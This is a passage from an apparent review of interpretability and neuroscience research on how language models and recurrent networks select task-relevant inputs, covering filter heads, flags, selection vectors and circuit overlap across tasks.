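The four selection tasks depend heavily on filter heads and largely share the same ones. Heads found on one of these tasks generally had a causality of at least 0.7 on the others, but those from the multiple-choice task transferred less well. Sharma and colleagues suggest that giving a letter may be simpler than producing the item itself.

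Tasks that used the same heads did not always encode the query in the same way. When the task was to name the first or last match, queries taken from one prompt worked well in other prompts for the same task but transferred poorly to other tasks. The researchers suspect that these queries mix the condition with information about the task, so a query might encode something like "the first building" rather than "building" and "first" separately. The heads could still be comparing queries with keys in the same way in each task.

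Heads found on counting tasks worked to some extent in selection, but the filter heads found on selection tasks failed in counting. Using the filter heads to insert a query for "fruit" into a prompt that asks for the number of vehicles failed to make the model count the fruits. One explanation is that the counting set contains some of the filter heads as well as others that counting needs. Patching only the filter heads would then leave those other heads with the old condition.

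The ablation results for the last two tasks are less decisive than they look. For match-checking, the 21 heads had low causality on their own task, so the search probably missed the heads that matter, and ablating the 21 shows little about the 79 filter heads. For counting, the ablation affected only the last token, so the model might still use filter heads at an earlier token, such as the end of the question, and pass the result on by another route. A stronger test would ablate the 79 heads at every token after the condition appears and measure how much worse the model counts.

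Counting also requires steps unrelated to checking a condition. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to count all the items in a list, without filtering. On lists of 3 to 15 common words, accuracy ranged from about 30% to 89%. When a model was wrong, a linear formula fitted to its residual stream still recovered the right number in 85–96% of cases. The errors therefore seem to arise late, when the model turns an internal count into an answer. This may also be why Llama-70B got only 67% of the counting prompts right in the filter-head study before any ablation.

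The counting study also found that two Qwen models and Gemma-27B all tended to give a nearby even number when the right answer was odd. Multiplying the output of a late MLP block by −0.5 corrected 20–25% of these errors in the Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma, so models can make the same mistake in different ways.

### When the question comes first

When Sharma and colleagues moved attention queries in Llama-70B between prompts that both put the question before the list, causality fell almost to zero. The model's answers would not have revealed this change, because it names the matching object with 99.3% accuracy whether the question comes before or after the list.

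They attribute this to the model now relying mainly on the eager method instead of the lazy one. A token's vector can contain information only from that token and earlier ones, so the vectors at "peach" can show whether a peach is the right answer only if the question comes first. The researchers call this stored result a flag. At the end of the prompt, the model only needs to find the flagged item.

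To test this, they first removed the flags by replacing the vectors at each item with vectors for the same word in a text that contained no question. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came first but only to 96.1% when it came last. The small drop in the second case shows that the replacement vectors still encoded what each item was, though they lacked information about whether it matched.

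The more revealing experiment planted a flag on a wrong item. Sharma and colleagues illustrate it with the list "watch, peach, truck, monkey, knife":

1. The destination prompt asks for the vehicle, so the model would normally answer "truck".
2. A source prompt asks for the fruit in the same list. The researchers copy the vectors at its last two tokens, in a single layer, into the destination run. They repeat the experiment for each layer.
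3. Another prompt asks for the animal. The researchers copy the vectors at "monkey" from this prompt, in all layers, into the destination run. If flags exist, "monkey" now has one.
4. They replace the vectors at every other item with vectors from prompts in which that item was a wrong answer. For "peach", for example, they could use a prompt that asks for furniture. No other item should now have a flag.

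Each possible answer points to a different source of information. "Truck" would mean that the model followed the question in the prompt, "peach" that it followed what the researchers inserted at the end, and "monkey" that it followed the flag.

When the question came first and the researchers made the step 2 change in an early layer, the model consistently chose "monkey". In late layers, roughly after layer 60 of 80, the same change copied the source prompt's finished answer, so the model chose "peach". When the question came last, inserting the flag made almost no difference.

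The choice of "monkey" also suggests that the flag records only that an item matched, whatever the condition was. Neither of the questions in steps 1 and 2 asked for an animal, so a model that looked for "an item marked as a vehicle" should not have chosen "monkey". Gemma-27B gave similar results.

### Both methods at once

The eager method does not switch the filter heads off. In Llama-70B, queries from question-first prompts still worked in question-last prompts 39.8% of the time, so the heads continue to encode the condition even when the model relies mainly on flags. The results for Gemma-27B cover all four combinations:

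| Query taken from | Inserted where the question comes last | Inserted where the question comes first |
|---|---|---|
| A question-last prompt | 0.824 | 0.412 |
| A question-first prompt | 0.190 | 0.055 |

The list in a question-first prompt already has its flags, so the score of 0.412 suggests that a strong enough query could still make the model choose an item without one. Accuracy was 46.1% after the flags were removed, well above chance for a list of five or six items, which also suggests that the model does not rely on flags alone.

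It is less clear how separate the two mechanisms are. The experiments show where the model stores a flag but not which components compute it. They also don't rule out that filter heads retrieve the flags. On question-first prompts, a filter head's query might encode "find the item that matched". This query would be much the same in every such prompt, so swapping in the query from another one would change almost nothing, and the head's causality would be close to zero even if the head were essential. Ablating the filter heads on question-first prompts would help to show whether they retrieve the flags.

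Even so, this is a stronger case of multiple realisation than the difference between names and colours. Both methods select the item that meets a stated condition, on the same lists and with nearly the same accuracy, so describing the function in more detail does not obviously split it into two. The methods also differ in how they select, since one tests the items at the end of the prompt, while the other tests them during reading and looks up the result. They fail under different interventions, as expected under Shapiro's criterion. But the two methods appear in different arrangements of one task. Across different conditions, languages and most forms of selection, the evidence favours a single shared mechanism.

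*Represented but misread* (2026) also fits the idea that models mix several methods. It compares models before and after further training by exchanging internal states between the two versions. When the question followed the text, the states after the text carried much or all of the difference between the versions. When the question came first, states before, within and after the text all contributed. These experiments tested the effects of training, not filtering, so they support the distinction between lazy and eager methods only indirectly.

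*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) studies how models retrieve something the prompt has linked to another item, which is closer to finding the colour of the cup. It builds on earlier work that found three mechanisms for this, including storing an item's position and looking there later, and searching for the item itself. Because one model may use different mechanisms on different prompts, the study estimates how often each one determines the answer. The same measure would suit filter heads and flags, since a single label for each word order doesn't show how much each method contributes.

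### Multiple-choice questions

Earlier work on selection concentrated on multiple-choice questions, where the model must choose an answer and then give its letter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied this in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They found "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the letter of the right option and raise its logit.

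An earlier head, 24.18, moves information from the text of the right option to the last token, and this information shapes the queries of the correct-letter heads, which do not appear to evaluate the options themselves. The queries then pick out a label partly by its place in the list, such as "the third option". When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this account explained only part of the heads' behaviour. A correct-letter head and a filter head could therefore have similar attention patterns even though one selects for "third" and the other for "clothing".

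Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, looked for heads that choose an option by its meaning, which they call select-and-copy heads. They scored each option by the dot product

$$S_i = q_N \cdot k_{t_i}$$

where $q_N$ is the head's query at the last token and $k_{t_i}$ is its key at the line break after option $i$, the first point at which the model has read the whole option. They left out the adjustment that a model normally makes for the distance between tokens.

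The option with the highest score was often a better answer than the model's own. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the best head in Llama-3.1-8B was right 64.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the model's output. Four of the select-and-copy heads beat the model's output on all four of the ordinary datasets that Tulchinskii and colleagues used. Ablating all the select-and-copy heads reduced the model's accuracy nearly to chance. But the heads were only partly shared across tasks, since those chosen on a simple exercise, finding an option that repeats a given word, did well on exam questions and reading comprehension but worse on HellaSwag and a dialogue test.

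In these prompts the question comes before the options, so the key at each line break could already contain a flag. A select-and-copy head would then be retrieving a result instead of testing the option. A high score could occur in either case. Planting flags, as in the experiment with the monkey, could show which one the head is doing.

Filter heads and correct-letter heads may also carry out successive steps in one computation. To see what filter heads pass on, Sharma and colleagues took the heads' outputs from a source prompt and inserted them into a multiple-choice prompt with the same items in a different order. This raised the logits of the source prompt's answer and its new letter, and also those of the item now in the answer's old position. The filter heads seem to pass on both the item and its position in the list, though the researchers consider the result inconclusive. Chinchilla's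 correct-letter heads rely partly on position, but these studies did not show the whole sequence in any one model.

The final step can vary even within multiple choice. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) found that only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer noticeably promoted any answer letter, and that some of these heads were specific to particular letters. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identified four heads in Qwen2.5-VL, which also accepts images, that ranked among the ten most selective with every set of option labels. How strongly these heads favoured one option still depended on the labels.

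## How do networks trained on laboratory tasks select the relevant input?

Unlike Llama-70B, a recurrent network cannot directly access earlier items in a list, so it has to process each input as it arrives. Neuroscientists study how it does this by comparing its activity with recordings from the brains of animals performing the same task.

### Motion or colour

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, showed two macaque monkeys a patch of moving red and green dots. On some trials the monkeys had to judge which way most of the dots were moving, and on others which colour was more common. They answered by looking at one of two targets. A cue indicated which judgement to make, so the same dots could require opposite answers. Both the motion and the colour were noisy, so it helped to add up the evidence over time.

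The researchers recorded from neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a region of prefrontal cortex that helps to control eye movements. Information about colour was still present there when the monkeys were judging motion, and information about motion was present when they were judging colour. The researchers therefore found no sign that the irrelevant input was blocked before it reached the part of the brain that makes the decision. Single neurons responded to mixtures of motion, colour, cue and upcoming choice, but the researchers could mostly separate these in the activity of the whole population. In one monkey, the patterns for colour and choice were too similar to separate, which suggested that the two animals processed colour differently.

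The researchers then trained a recurrent network on the same task. Its activity resembled the recordings, and because they knew all its weights, they could work out how it ignored the irrelevant evidence.

### How a pulse of evidence moves a decision

The state of a recurrent network is a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. In the trained network, there are points where the state stays put when no evidence arrives. These points lie close together along a line, which neuroscientists call a line attractor. The state's position on the line records the running total of evidence for one answer over the other, and the network can hold any total until more evidence arrives. The direction of the line is the choice axis.

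A brief pulse of evidence pushes the state by an input vector $i$, usually off the line. The state then relaxes back to the line, but not necessarily to the point it started from. Near the line, the dynamics are roughly linear:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = Mr$$

Here $r$ is the displacement from the starting point, and the matrix $M$ depends on the recurrent connections. Any displacement is a sum of parts along the eigenvectors of $M$, the directions that $M$ stretches or shrinks without turning. Each part changes independently, in proportion to $e^{\lambda_j t}$, where $\lambda_j$ is the eigenvalue for that direction. The eigenvalue for the choice axis is 0, so that part of the displacement never changes. The other eigenvalues have negative real parts, so the other parts die away. A pulse therefore leaves behind only its part along the choice axis $v_0$, and a dot product gives its size:

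$$r_{\text{final}} = (s \cdot i)\,v_0$$

The selection vector $s$ is the left eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue 0, scaled so that $s \cdot v_0 = 1$.

The selection vector need not point along the choice axis. A pulse at right angles to the axis can still change the decision, if the network turns it into movement along the line as the state relaxes. A two-dimensional example is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

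The choice axis is $(1,0)$ and the selection vector is $(1,1)$. After a pulse $i = (0,1)$, the state at time $t$ is $(1-e^{-t},\, e^{-t})$. Its position along the choice axis rises from 0 towards 1, the value given by $s \cdot i$. If we change the top right entry of $M$ to 0, the selection vector becomes $(1,0)$, and the same pulse decays without affecting the decision.

Mante and colleagues proposed that the cue makes a change of this kind. On their account, evidence about colour always reaches the network, but the recurrent dynamics turn it into movement along the choice axis only when colour is relevant.

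### Three ways to ignore evidence

The selection vector is not the only thing that could change with the cue. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, derived a general condition. For any feature, such as colour, a pulse must have a larger effect when the feature is relevant (R) than when it is irrelevant (I):

$$\Delta(s \cdot i) = s_R \cdot i_R - s_I \cdot i_I > 0$$

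Let $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{i}$ be the averages over the two contexts, and $\Delta s$ and $\Delta i$ the differences, relevant minus irrelevant. Then $s_R = \bar{s} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta s$ and $s_I = \bar{s} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta s$, and likewise for $i$. When we substitute these and multiply out, half of the terms cancel, which leaves

$$\Delta(s \cdot i) = \bar{s} \cdot \Delta i + \Delta s \cdot \bar{i}$$

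The change in the input can be split further, into a part parallel to the choice axis and a part at right angles to it:

$$\Delta(s \cdot i) = \underbrace{\bar{s} \cdot \Delta i_{\parallel}}_{\text{direct input modulation}} + \underbrace{\bar{s} \cdot \Delta i_{\perp}}_{\text{indirect input modulation}} + \underbrace{\Delta s \cdot \bar{i}}_{\text{selection vector modulation}}$$

In direct input modulation, a relevant pulse directly pushes the state further along the choice axis. In indirect input modulation, the cue changes the pulse in some other direction, and the recurrent dynamics turn that change into movement along the choice axis. In selection vector modulation, the pulse stays the same, but the recurrent dynamics change how far it moves the state along the axis.

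The table gives a simple case of each. The choice axis is $(1,0)$ throughout, and every pulse has an effect of 1 when relevant and 0 when irrelevant.

| Mechanism | $s \cdot i$ when relevant | $s \cdot i$ when irrelevant | Term that accounts for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input modulation | $(1,0)\cdot(1,0)=1$ | $(1,0)\cdot(0,0)=0$ | $\bar{s}\cdot\Delta i_{\parallel}=(1,0)\cdot(1,0)=1$ |
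| Indirect input modulation | $(1,1)\cdot(0,1)=1$ | $(1,1)\cdot(0,0)=0$ | $\bar{s}\cdot\Delta i_{\perp}=(1,1)\cdot(0,1)=1$ |
| Selection vector modulation | $(1,1)\cdot(0,1)=1$ | $(1,0)\cdot(0,1)=0$ | $\Delta s\cdot\bar{i}=(0,1)\cdot(0,1)=1$ |

The three mechanisms produce the same final effects but differ in timing. With direct input modulation, relevant and irrelevant pulses have different effects on the choice axis immediately. With the other two, both kinds of pulse first move the state to the same position along the axis, and the difference builds up only as the state relaxes.

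The three terms add up to the whole difference, so Pagan and colleagues plot each network as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents one pure mechanism, and the other points represent mixtures. Suppose that when an input loses relevance, $s$ changes from $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$ and $i$ changes from $(0,1)$ to $(0,0)$. The indirect term and the selection vector term are then both ½, so the network lies halfway between those two corners. Either change alone would have produced the whole difference, and the formula splits it equally between them.

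The triangle applies only if the choice axis points the same way in both contexts. If the axis rotates, there is a fourth term, and the triangle becomes a tetrahedron.

The formula also shows that the monkey recordings do not rule out input modulation. If $s = (1,1)$ in both contexts, and the input is $(0,1)$ when the feature is relevant and $(-1,1)$ when it is irrelevant, the effects are again 1 and 0, and the difference comes entirely from direct input modulation. Yet the irrelevant input is longer than the relevant one, so a researcher who measured only signal strength would find more information about the feature when it was irrelevant.

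### Rats that select at different speeds

To see which mechanisms animals use, Pagan and colleagues trained rats on a version of the task that used sounds. In each trial, a rat heard 1.3 seconds of short tones, about 40 per second. Each tone was high or low and came from the left or the right. A cue indicated whether the rat should judge location or frequency. In location trials, the rat had to turn towards the side that had played more tones. In frequency trials, it had to turn right if more of the tones were high and left if more were low.

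The researchers recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats. They knew exactly when each pulse of sound occurred, so they could estimate how one pulse moved a rat's neural activity along the choice axis over the next 0.65 seconds. For each rat and each feature, they subtracted the response to an irrelevant pulse from the response to a relevant one and fitted a straight line to the difference. A flat line indicates direct input modulation, while a rising line indicates one or both of the slower mechanisms.

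The slopes varied widely across rats, though all the rats performed well. They also varied within single rats, and a rat's slope for location did not predict its slope for frequency.

The rats' behaviour suggests that this variation is not just noise in the recordings. If a rat uses a slow mechanism, the cue has no time to affect a pulse that comes just before the decision, so relevant and irrelevant pulses should differ less in their influence towards the end of a trial. With a fast mechanism, the difference should last throughout the trial. The researchers predicted an inverse relationship between the neural and behavioural slopes, and the correlation across both features in the seven rats was −0.73. The neural measure used pulses from the first half of each trial and the behavioural measure used pulses from the second half, so the two shared no pulses. Behaviour varied similarly in a larger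 group of 18 rats.

These results show that the rats used different amounts of direct input modulation, but not how the rest divided between indirect input modulation and selection vector modulation, because the researchers could not observe the selection vector. Changes in recurrent dynamics could also look like direct input modulation if they acted faster than the recordings could resolve. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, had the same difficulty with monkeys. Two models fitted prefrontal cortex activity equally well, one with recurrent dynamics that changed with context and one with subtle changes to the inputs.

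By Shapiro's criterion, changing the input and changing the dynamics are different ways to select. They may take place in different parts of the brain, since the input could change in sensory areas before it reaches the region that makes the decision. But the rats varied smoothly in speed instead of falling into distinct groups, so it makes more sense to ask how much each mechanism contributes than which one a rat has. The grain objection also has some force here, because fast and slow rats do not perform quite the same function if we describe it finely enough to include how they treat evidence that arrives late.

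### What training finds and what is possible

In artificial networks, researchers can calculate the otherwise unobservable selection vector from the weights. Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 recurrent networks of 100 units from different random starting weights, using the standard method of adjusting the weights step by step to reduce errors. All the networks learned the task, and most ended up near the corner for selection vector modulation.

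Mante and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about their network, but their analysis could not have led to any other. Each unit has a total input and an output, which is a nonlinear function of that input. If we describe the network by its outputs, the linear approximation is

$$\tau\frac{dr}{dt} = -r + DWr + Di$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed of the network, $W$ contains the recurrent weights and $D$ contains the gain of each unit, meaning how strongly its output responds to a small change in its input. The cue moves the resting state and so changes the gains. Both the recurrent term and the input term contain $D$, so both can differ between contexts. Mante and colleagues described the network by its total inputs instead. In that version the gains affect only the recurrent term, so every network appears to use pure selection vector modulation.

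Both descriptions of the same network are correct, so whether a network selects by changing its inputs depends partly on which quantities researchers use to describe its state. Pagan and colleagues had good reason to use outputs, which correspond to the firing rates that neuroscientists record. But disagreement about a mechanism can come from the choice of variables as well as from the network.

Pagan and colleagues also built networks that use the other mechanisms. They kept a trained network's recurrent weights and calculated new input weights for the evidence. All three terms in the decomposition depend linearly on these input weights. To obtain pure selection vector modulation, for example, they chose weights that made the third term large and the other two zero, and that gave irrelevant pulses no effect. This method let them place a network anywhere in the triangle.

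Engineered networks throughout the triangle performed the task, and their average activity resembled the recordings from animals. Training had therefore missed most of the workable solutions. A researcher who examined only the 1,000 trained networks might have concluded that there was essentially one way to do the task.

Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, found that training can also lead to the opposite side of the triangle. They restricted the recurrent weights of a network with $N$ units to a sum of $R$ simple matrices:

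$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R} m_r n_r^\top$$

The number $R$ is the rank. Networks of rank one can learn the task, but in all of those that Zhang and colleagues trained, the selection vector kept the same direction in both contexts. The reason follows from the linear approximation above. With $W = mn^\top/N$ and time measured in units of $\tau$, the matrix of the dynamics is $M = -I + Dmn^\top/N$, and

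$$n^\top M = \left(\frac{n^\top D m}{N} - 1\right)n^\top$$

So $n$ is a left eigenvector of $M$ whatever the gains are. The selection vector always points along $n$, which means the cue can change only the input. Like the engineered networks, these networks still carried information about the irrelevant feature, in directions at right angles to the selection vector.

Zhang and colleagues then designed a rank-three network, with one extra rank for each feature, that selects purely by selection vector modulation. The mechanism a network can use therefore depends partly on the rank of its connectivity.

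### Two features in one network

Most of this variation is between individuals performing the same task, so it resembles Putnam's comparison of octopuses and mammals more than a comparison of two tasks in one network. But judging location and judging frequency are different tasks in a narrow sense, and a single network can select the two features by different mechanisms.

A two-dimensional example shows how. Let the selection vector be $(1,0)$ in the location context and $(1,1)$ in the frequency context:

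- A frequency pulse pushes the state by $(0,1)$ in both contexts. Its effect is 1 in the frequency context and 0 in the location context, entirely through selection vector modulation.
- A location pulse pushes the state by $(1,0)$ in the location context and by $(0,0)$ in the frequency context. Its effects are 1 and 0, entirely through direct input modulation.

In the engineered networks too, Pagan and colleagues could choose each feature's mechanism independently, because each feature has its own input weights. The slopes for location and frequency were unrelated, which suggests that rats also combine the mechanisms differently for each feature, but this evidence comes from seven animals and concerns only the speed of selection.

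Even so, the network uses much of the same mechanism for both features. Evidence about location and evidence about frequency move its state along the same choice axis, and the same recurrent connections add up both kinds of evidence. Similarly, GPT-2 Medium uses the same heads to copy the answer whether it is a name or a colour, but different heads to determine which answer they copy.

### Networks that perform many tasks

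Networks trained on many tasks allow a wider comparison. Earlier researchers trained one recurrent network on 20 tasks and found that its units formed clusters. Disabling a cluster impaired a group of tasks that shared an operation. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) used networks trained on 15 tasks to try to explain why.

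In some of these tasks, the network had to respond in the direction of a stimulus, and in others in the opposite direction. Depending on the task, it had to respond at once, wait for a signal or remember the stimulus after it had gone. Stimuli could arrive through two channels, or modalities, and some tasks required the network to ignore one modality. A separate rule input specified the task.

Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, the states at which a network stays put while its input is constant. To compare tasks A and B, they changed the rule input gradually from one to the other:

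$$u_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,u_A + \alpha\,u_B$$

They found the fixed points again at each step. If a fixed point moved smoothly as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1, they counted it as shared by both tasks. They call a pattern of dynamics around such points a dynamical motif when it recurs wherever the network needs the same computation.

One motif is a ring of fixed points, each of which stores a different direction. Two tasks that required attention to different modalities used the same ring for memory. Two categorization tasks shared a motif that moved the network's state away from the boundary between categories. Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared motifs, so limited network size alone does not explain the sharing.

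Some of the networks also shared a motif for selection. The rule input arrives before the stimulus and moves the state to a starting point that determines whether the network amplifies modality 1 or modality 2. Tasks that need similar processing start from nearby states, so they can reuse the same dynamics. In the terms of Pagan and colleagues, moving the starting point could change the input vector, the selection vector or both, since each unit's gain depends on the state.

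The effects of disabling clusters of units were consistent with this. One cluster mattered only in tasks with a delayed response, and other clusters were specific to modality 1 or modality 2. Several tasks therefore seem to share components for each modality, rather than each task having its own full set. It is less clear that these components select the relevant input, because units that only represent the stimuli in modality 2 would also be needed in every task that uses those stimuli.

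Not every pair of tasks shared a motif. One task required a delayed response in the opposite direction to the stimulus, and another an immediate response towards it. Activity in these tasks occupied mostly different dimensions, and the relevant fixed point jumped to a new location as the researchers changed the rule input. They caution that a different path between the two rule inputs might have revealed a shared fixed point.

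A smooth path does not by itself show that the mechanisms at its two ends are of the same kind, since Pagan and colleagues could engineer a continuous series of networks from pure direct input modulation to none at all. Driscoll and colleagues have better evidence for the category tasks, where the shared fixed point moved smoothly and stayed similarly unstable at every step.

### Separating tasks when units are mixed

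Clusters of units appear mainly in networks whose units cannot have negative outputs. In networks using the hyperbolic tangent function, whose outputs range from −1 to 1, Driscoll and colleagues found similar groupings of tasks, but not in individual units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* tested this by ablation. For two tasks, it looked for one set of dimensions whose removal would impair only the first task and another whose removal would impair only the second. The score is the smaller of the two accuracy losses on the targeted tasks minus the larger of the two losses on the tasks meant to be spared, or 0 if the result is negative. A score of 1 would mean perfect separation.

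The researchers compared a task that requires responding in the direction opposite a stimulus with one that requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In hyperbolic tangent networks, the score was 0.00 when they removed single units. It rose to 0.37 when they could rotate the space first, and to 0.47 when they could also stretch it.

The pair of tasks most relevant to selection did not separate. In both tasks the network had to choose the stronger of two stimuli in modality 1, but in one of them it also had to ignore stimuli in modality 2. The best score for this pair was 0.05 with non-negative units and 0.002 with the hyperbolic tangent. Selection could still have its own machinery, because a high score requires each task to depend on something the other can do without, and the task with distractors probably needs everything that the task without them needs. A better test would be to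 look for an ablation that impairs performance only on the task with distractors.

The motion and colour task suits this method better because it requires selection in both contexts. The researchers trained ten new networks on it. Removing units did not separate the two judgements, and neither did rotating the space before removing dimensions, but a map that could also stretch the space did. Removing 15 dimensions for motion reduced accuracy on motion by about 39% and accuracy on colour by less than 4%, and removing 15 dimensions for colour had the opposite effect. Random maps with the same amount of stretching produced almost no separation, so the flexibility of the method does not explain the result.

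The networks therefore process motion and colour in separable parts of their activity. Ablation does not reveal how each part works, so the selection mechanisms for motion and colour could still be copies of each other.

The researchers also used a method that Mante and colleagues had used to find the single directions that best predict the strength of motion and colour. These directions predicted both well, but removing any one of them changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, so a direction can carry information about a feature without the network depending on it.

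### Gates in a small transformer

Working memory also requires selection, because a person has to decide what to store and later what to retrieve. Many neuroscientists think the brain does this with an input gate, which controls what enters memory, and an output gate, which controls which stored item affects a response. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks* (Traylor, Merullo and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether a transformer would learn something similar without gates in its design.

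The task has two memory registers, each holding one symbol. At every step the model receives an instruction ("store" or "ignore"), the name of a register and a symbol. It has to output whether the symbol matches the one already in that register. If the instruction is "store", the new symbol then replaces the old one. For example, if register 0 holds a 5 and the next step is "ignore, register 0, 4", the right answer is "different" and the register still holds the 5.

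The model had two layers with two attention heads each and no MLP blocks. The version that Traylor and colleagues analysed answered every test question correctly. Its first layer gathers the instruction, register and symbol of each step into one vector. To answer a question, the second layer attends mainly to the step that last stored something in the relevant register.

The keys act as the input gate. Steps with "store" received 86.8% of the second layer's attention, and steps with "ignore" received 0.4%. When the researchers replaced the keys for a stored step with those from a run in which the instruction was "ignore", attention moved away from that step in every case. The queries act as the output gate, because they specify which register to look up. When the researchers inserted a query that specified the other register, attention moved to the symbol in that register, and the answer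 changed accordingly.

The small transformer combines two methods that Sharma and colleagues found in Llama-70B. Its "store" mark resembles a flag, because the model computes it when it processes the item and uses it later. Its register lookup resembles a filter head, which matches a condition in the query to a property in the key. In the small transformer the two are parts of one lookup, whereas in Llama-70B the balance between them depends on the position of the question. The input gate also differs from a recurrent network's, because the transformer doesn't have to discard the symbols it ignores. They remain in the vectors of earlier tokens, but later tokens don't attend to them.

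It is unclear whether one mechanism serves both registers. The researchers always patched the two heads in a layer together, so each head could have specialised in one register, in which case the two heads would be copies of one mechanism.

Traylor and colleagues trained 20 more models from different starting weights. Five reached perfect accuracy, and the rest scored between 94% and 99.99%. The researchers tested whether patching the keys of the stored step, or the query for the answer, would change each model's answer. Three of the five perfect models soon reached 100% on both tests during training. Some of the others scored as low as 49%, and the researchers suggest that these models may rely on a strategy other than gating. But the tests changed the keys of only one step, so a model that spread the information about what it had stored over several steps could fail them and still use gates.

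## How much do circuits overlap across many tasks?

The language-model experiments so far mostly compare two tasks, or a few of the same type, so they cannot show whether the shared components have anything to do with selection or whether the model needs them for everything. Broader comparisons, which include tasks as different as addition and grammar, seem to give conflicting results. In some, unrelated tasks use mostly the same components, while in others even similar tasks share few connections.

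### Whole heads and MLP blocks

Li and Subramani studied five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Of their six tasks, the names task and a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a short passage clearly require selection. The other four are two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

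They found circuits with two methods, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) and RelP (relevance patching). EAP-IG compares a prompt $x$ with a corrupted prompt $x'$ that has a different right answer. The score of a component $c$ is

$$\hat{e}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

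where $a_c$ is the component's output, $z$ and $z'$ are the vectors for the tokens of the two prompts, and $L$ is the log-probability of the right answer. The first factor is the change in the component's output between the prompts. The second is the sensitivity of the answer to that output, averaged over $m$ steps from one prompt to the other. RelP also multiplies a change by a sensitivity, but calculates the sensitivity differently.

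For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani took the top-scoring 10% of components. They defined a task's circuit as the components that appear for at least half of its prompts, and reuse as the share of a prompt's components that belong to that circuit, averaged over prompts. They then repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
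|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

When circuits are made up of whole components, different prompts for the same task use largely the same ones. But ablating a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit does, so the specificity gap is small. Replacing the components' outputs with averages instead of zeros gave similar gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points.

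Some of this overlap is almost unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. EAP-IG scores MLP blocks so highly that they make up nearly all of a typical 24-component circuit. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, a Jaccard index of at least 0.85. In the Gemma models, the actual index for pairs of tasks ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Overlap was lower in the Llama and Qwen models, whose circuits contain more attention heads.

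Li and Subramani separately ablated the components that each pair of circuits shared and those exclusive to one circuit. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For both selection tasks, removing the exclusive components did little more harm than removing random ones.

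RelP found that the colour question's circuit was most like those for the science questions, with a Jaccard index between 0.46 and 0.86. All three tasks are multiple choice, and their corrupted prompts are the originals with the options reordered. The method therefore selects for components that track which letter goes with the right answer. These circuits may be involved more in choosing a letter than in finding an object's colour.

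### Neurons and features

Neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlap, apart from those for the two sets of science questions. Ablating a task's circuit harms performance on that task much more than on the others. However, the circuit contains only about 4% of the neurons that are important for a typical prompt.

The names task is an exception to the high specificity, because ablating its neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy. Li and Subramani investigated this in Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents the residual stream as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they removed the 256 features that recurred across names prompts, but removing each prompt's own top 10% of features made the right name at least 100,000 times less probable.

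They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The comparison is uneven, since the top 10% amounts to at least 1,000 features. The features that change might instead represent the names themselves, while the same attention heads select between the names each time. That would fit the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small, whose position signal works whatever the names are. A mechanism can therefore look inconsistent because the units chosen for the analysis represent the content it works on.

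### What all six tasks share

In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 17 components: 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks and three of its 672 attention heads. Li and Subramani suggest that the MLP blocks do general work such as storing knowledge and converting tokens into a useful form, though they did not test this.

They did examine where the three heads attend from the last token, using 16 prompts per task:

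- Head 4.10 gives 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern known as an attention sink.
- Head 9.21 divides its attention mainly between that marker and the body of the prompt. In multiple-choice questions, it attends to the answer letters more than most heads do.
- Head 15.18 gives 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, a larger share than 99.9% of the model's heads. It gives 47% to the names in the names task, 47% to the truth values in logical expressions and 34% to the digits in addition.

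Head 15.18 is the most interesting of these for selection because it finds the important words in quite different tasks, but attending to both names does not amount to choosing between them.

### Formal and functional tasks

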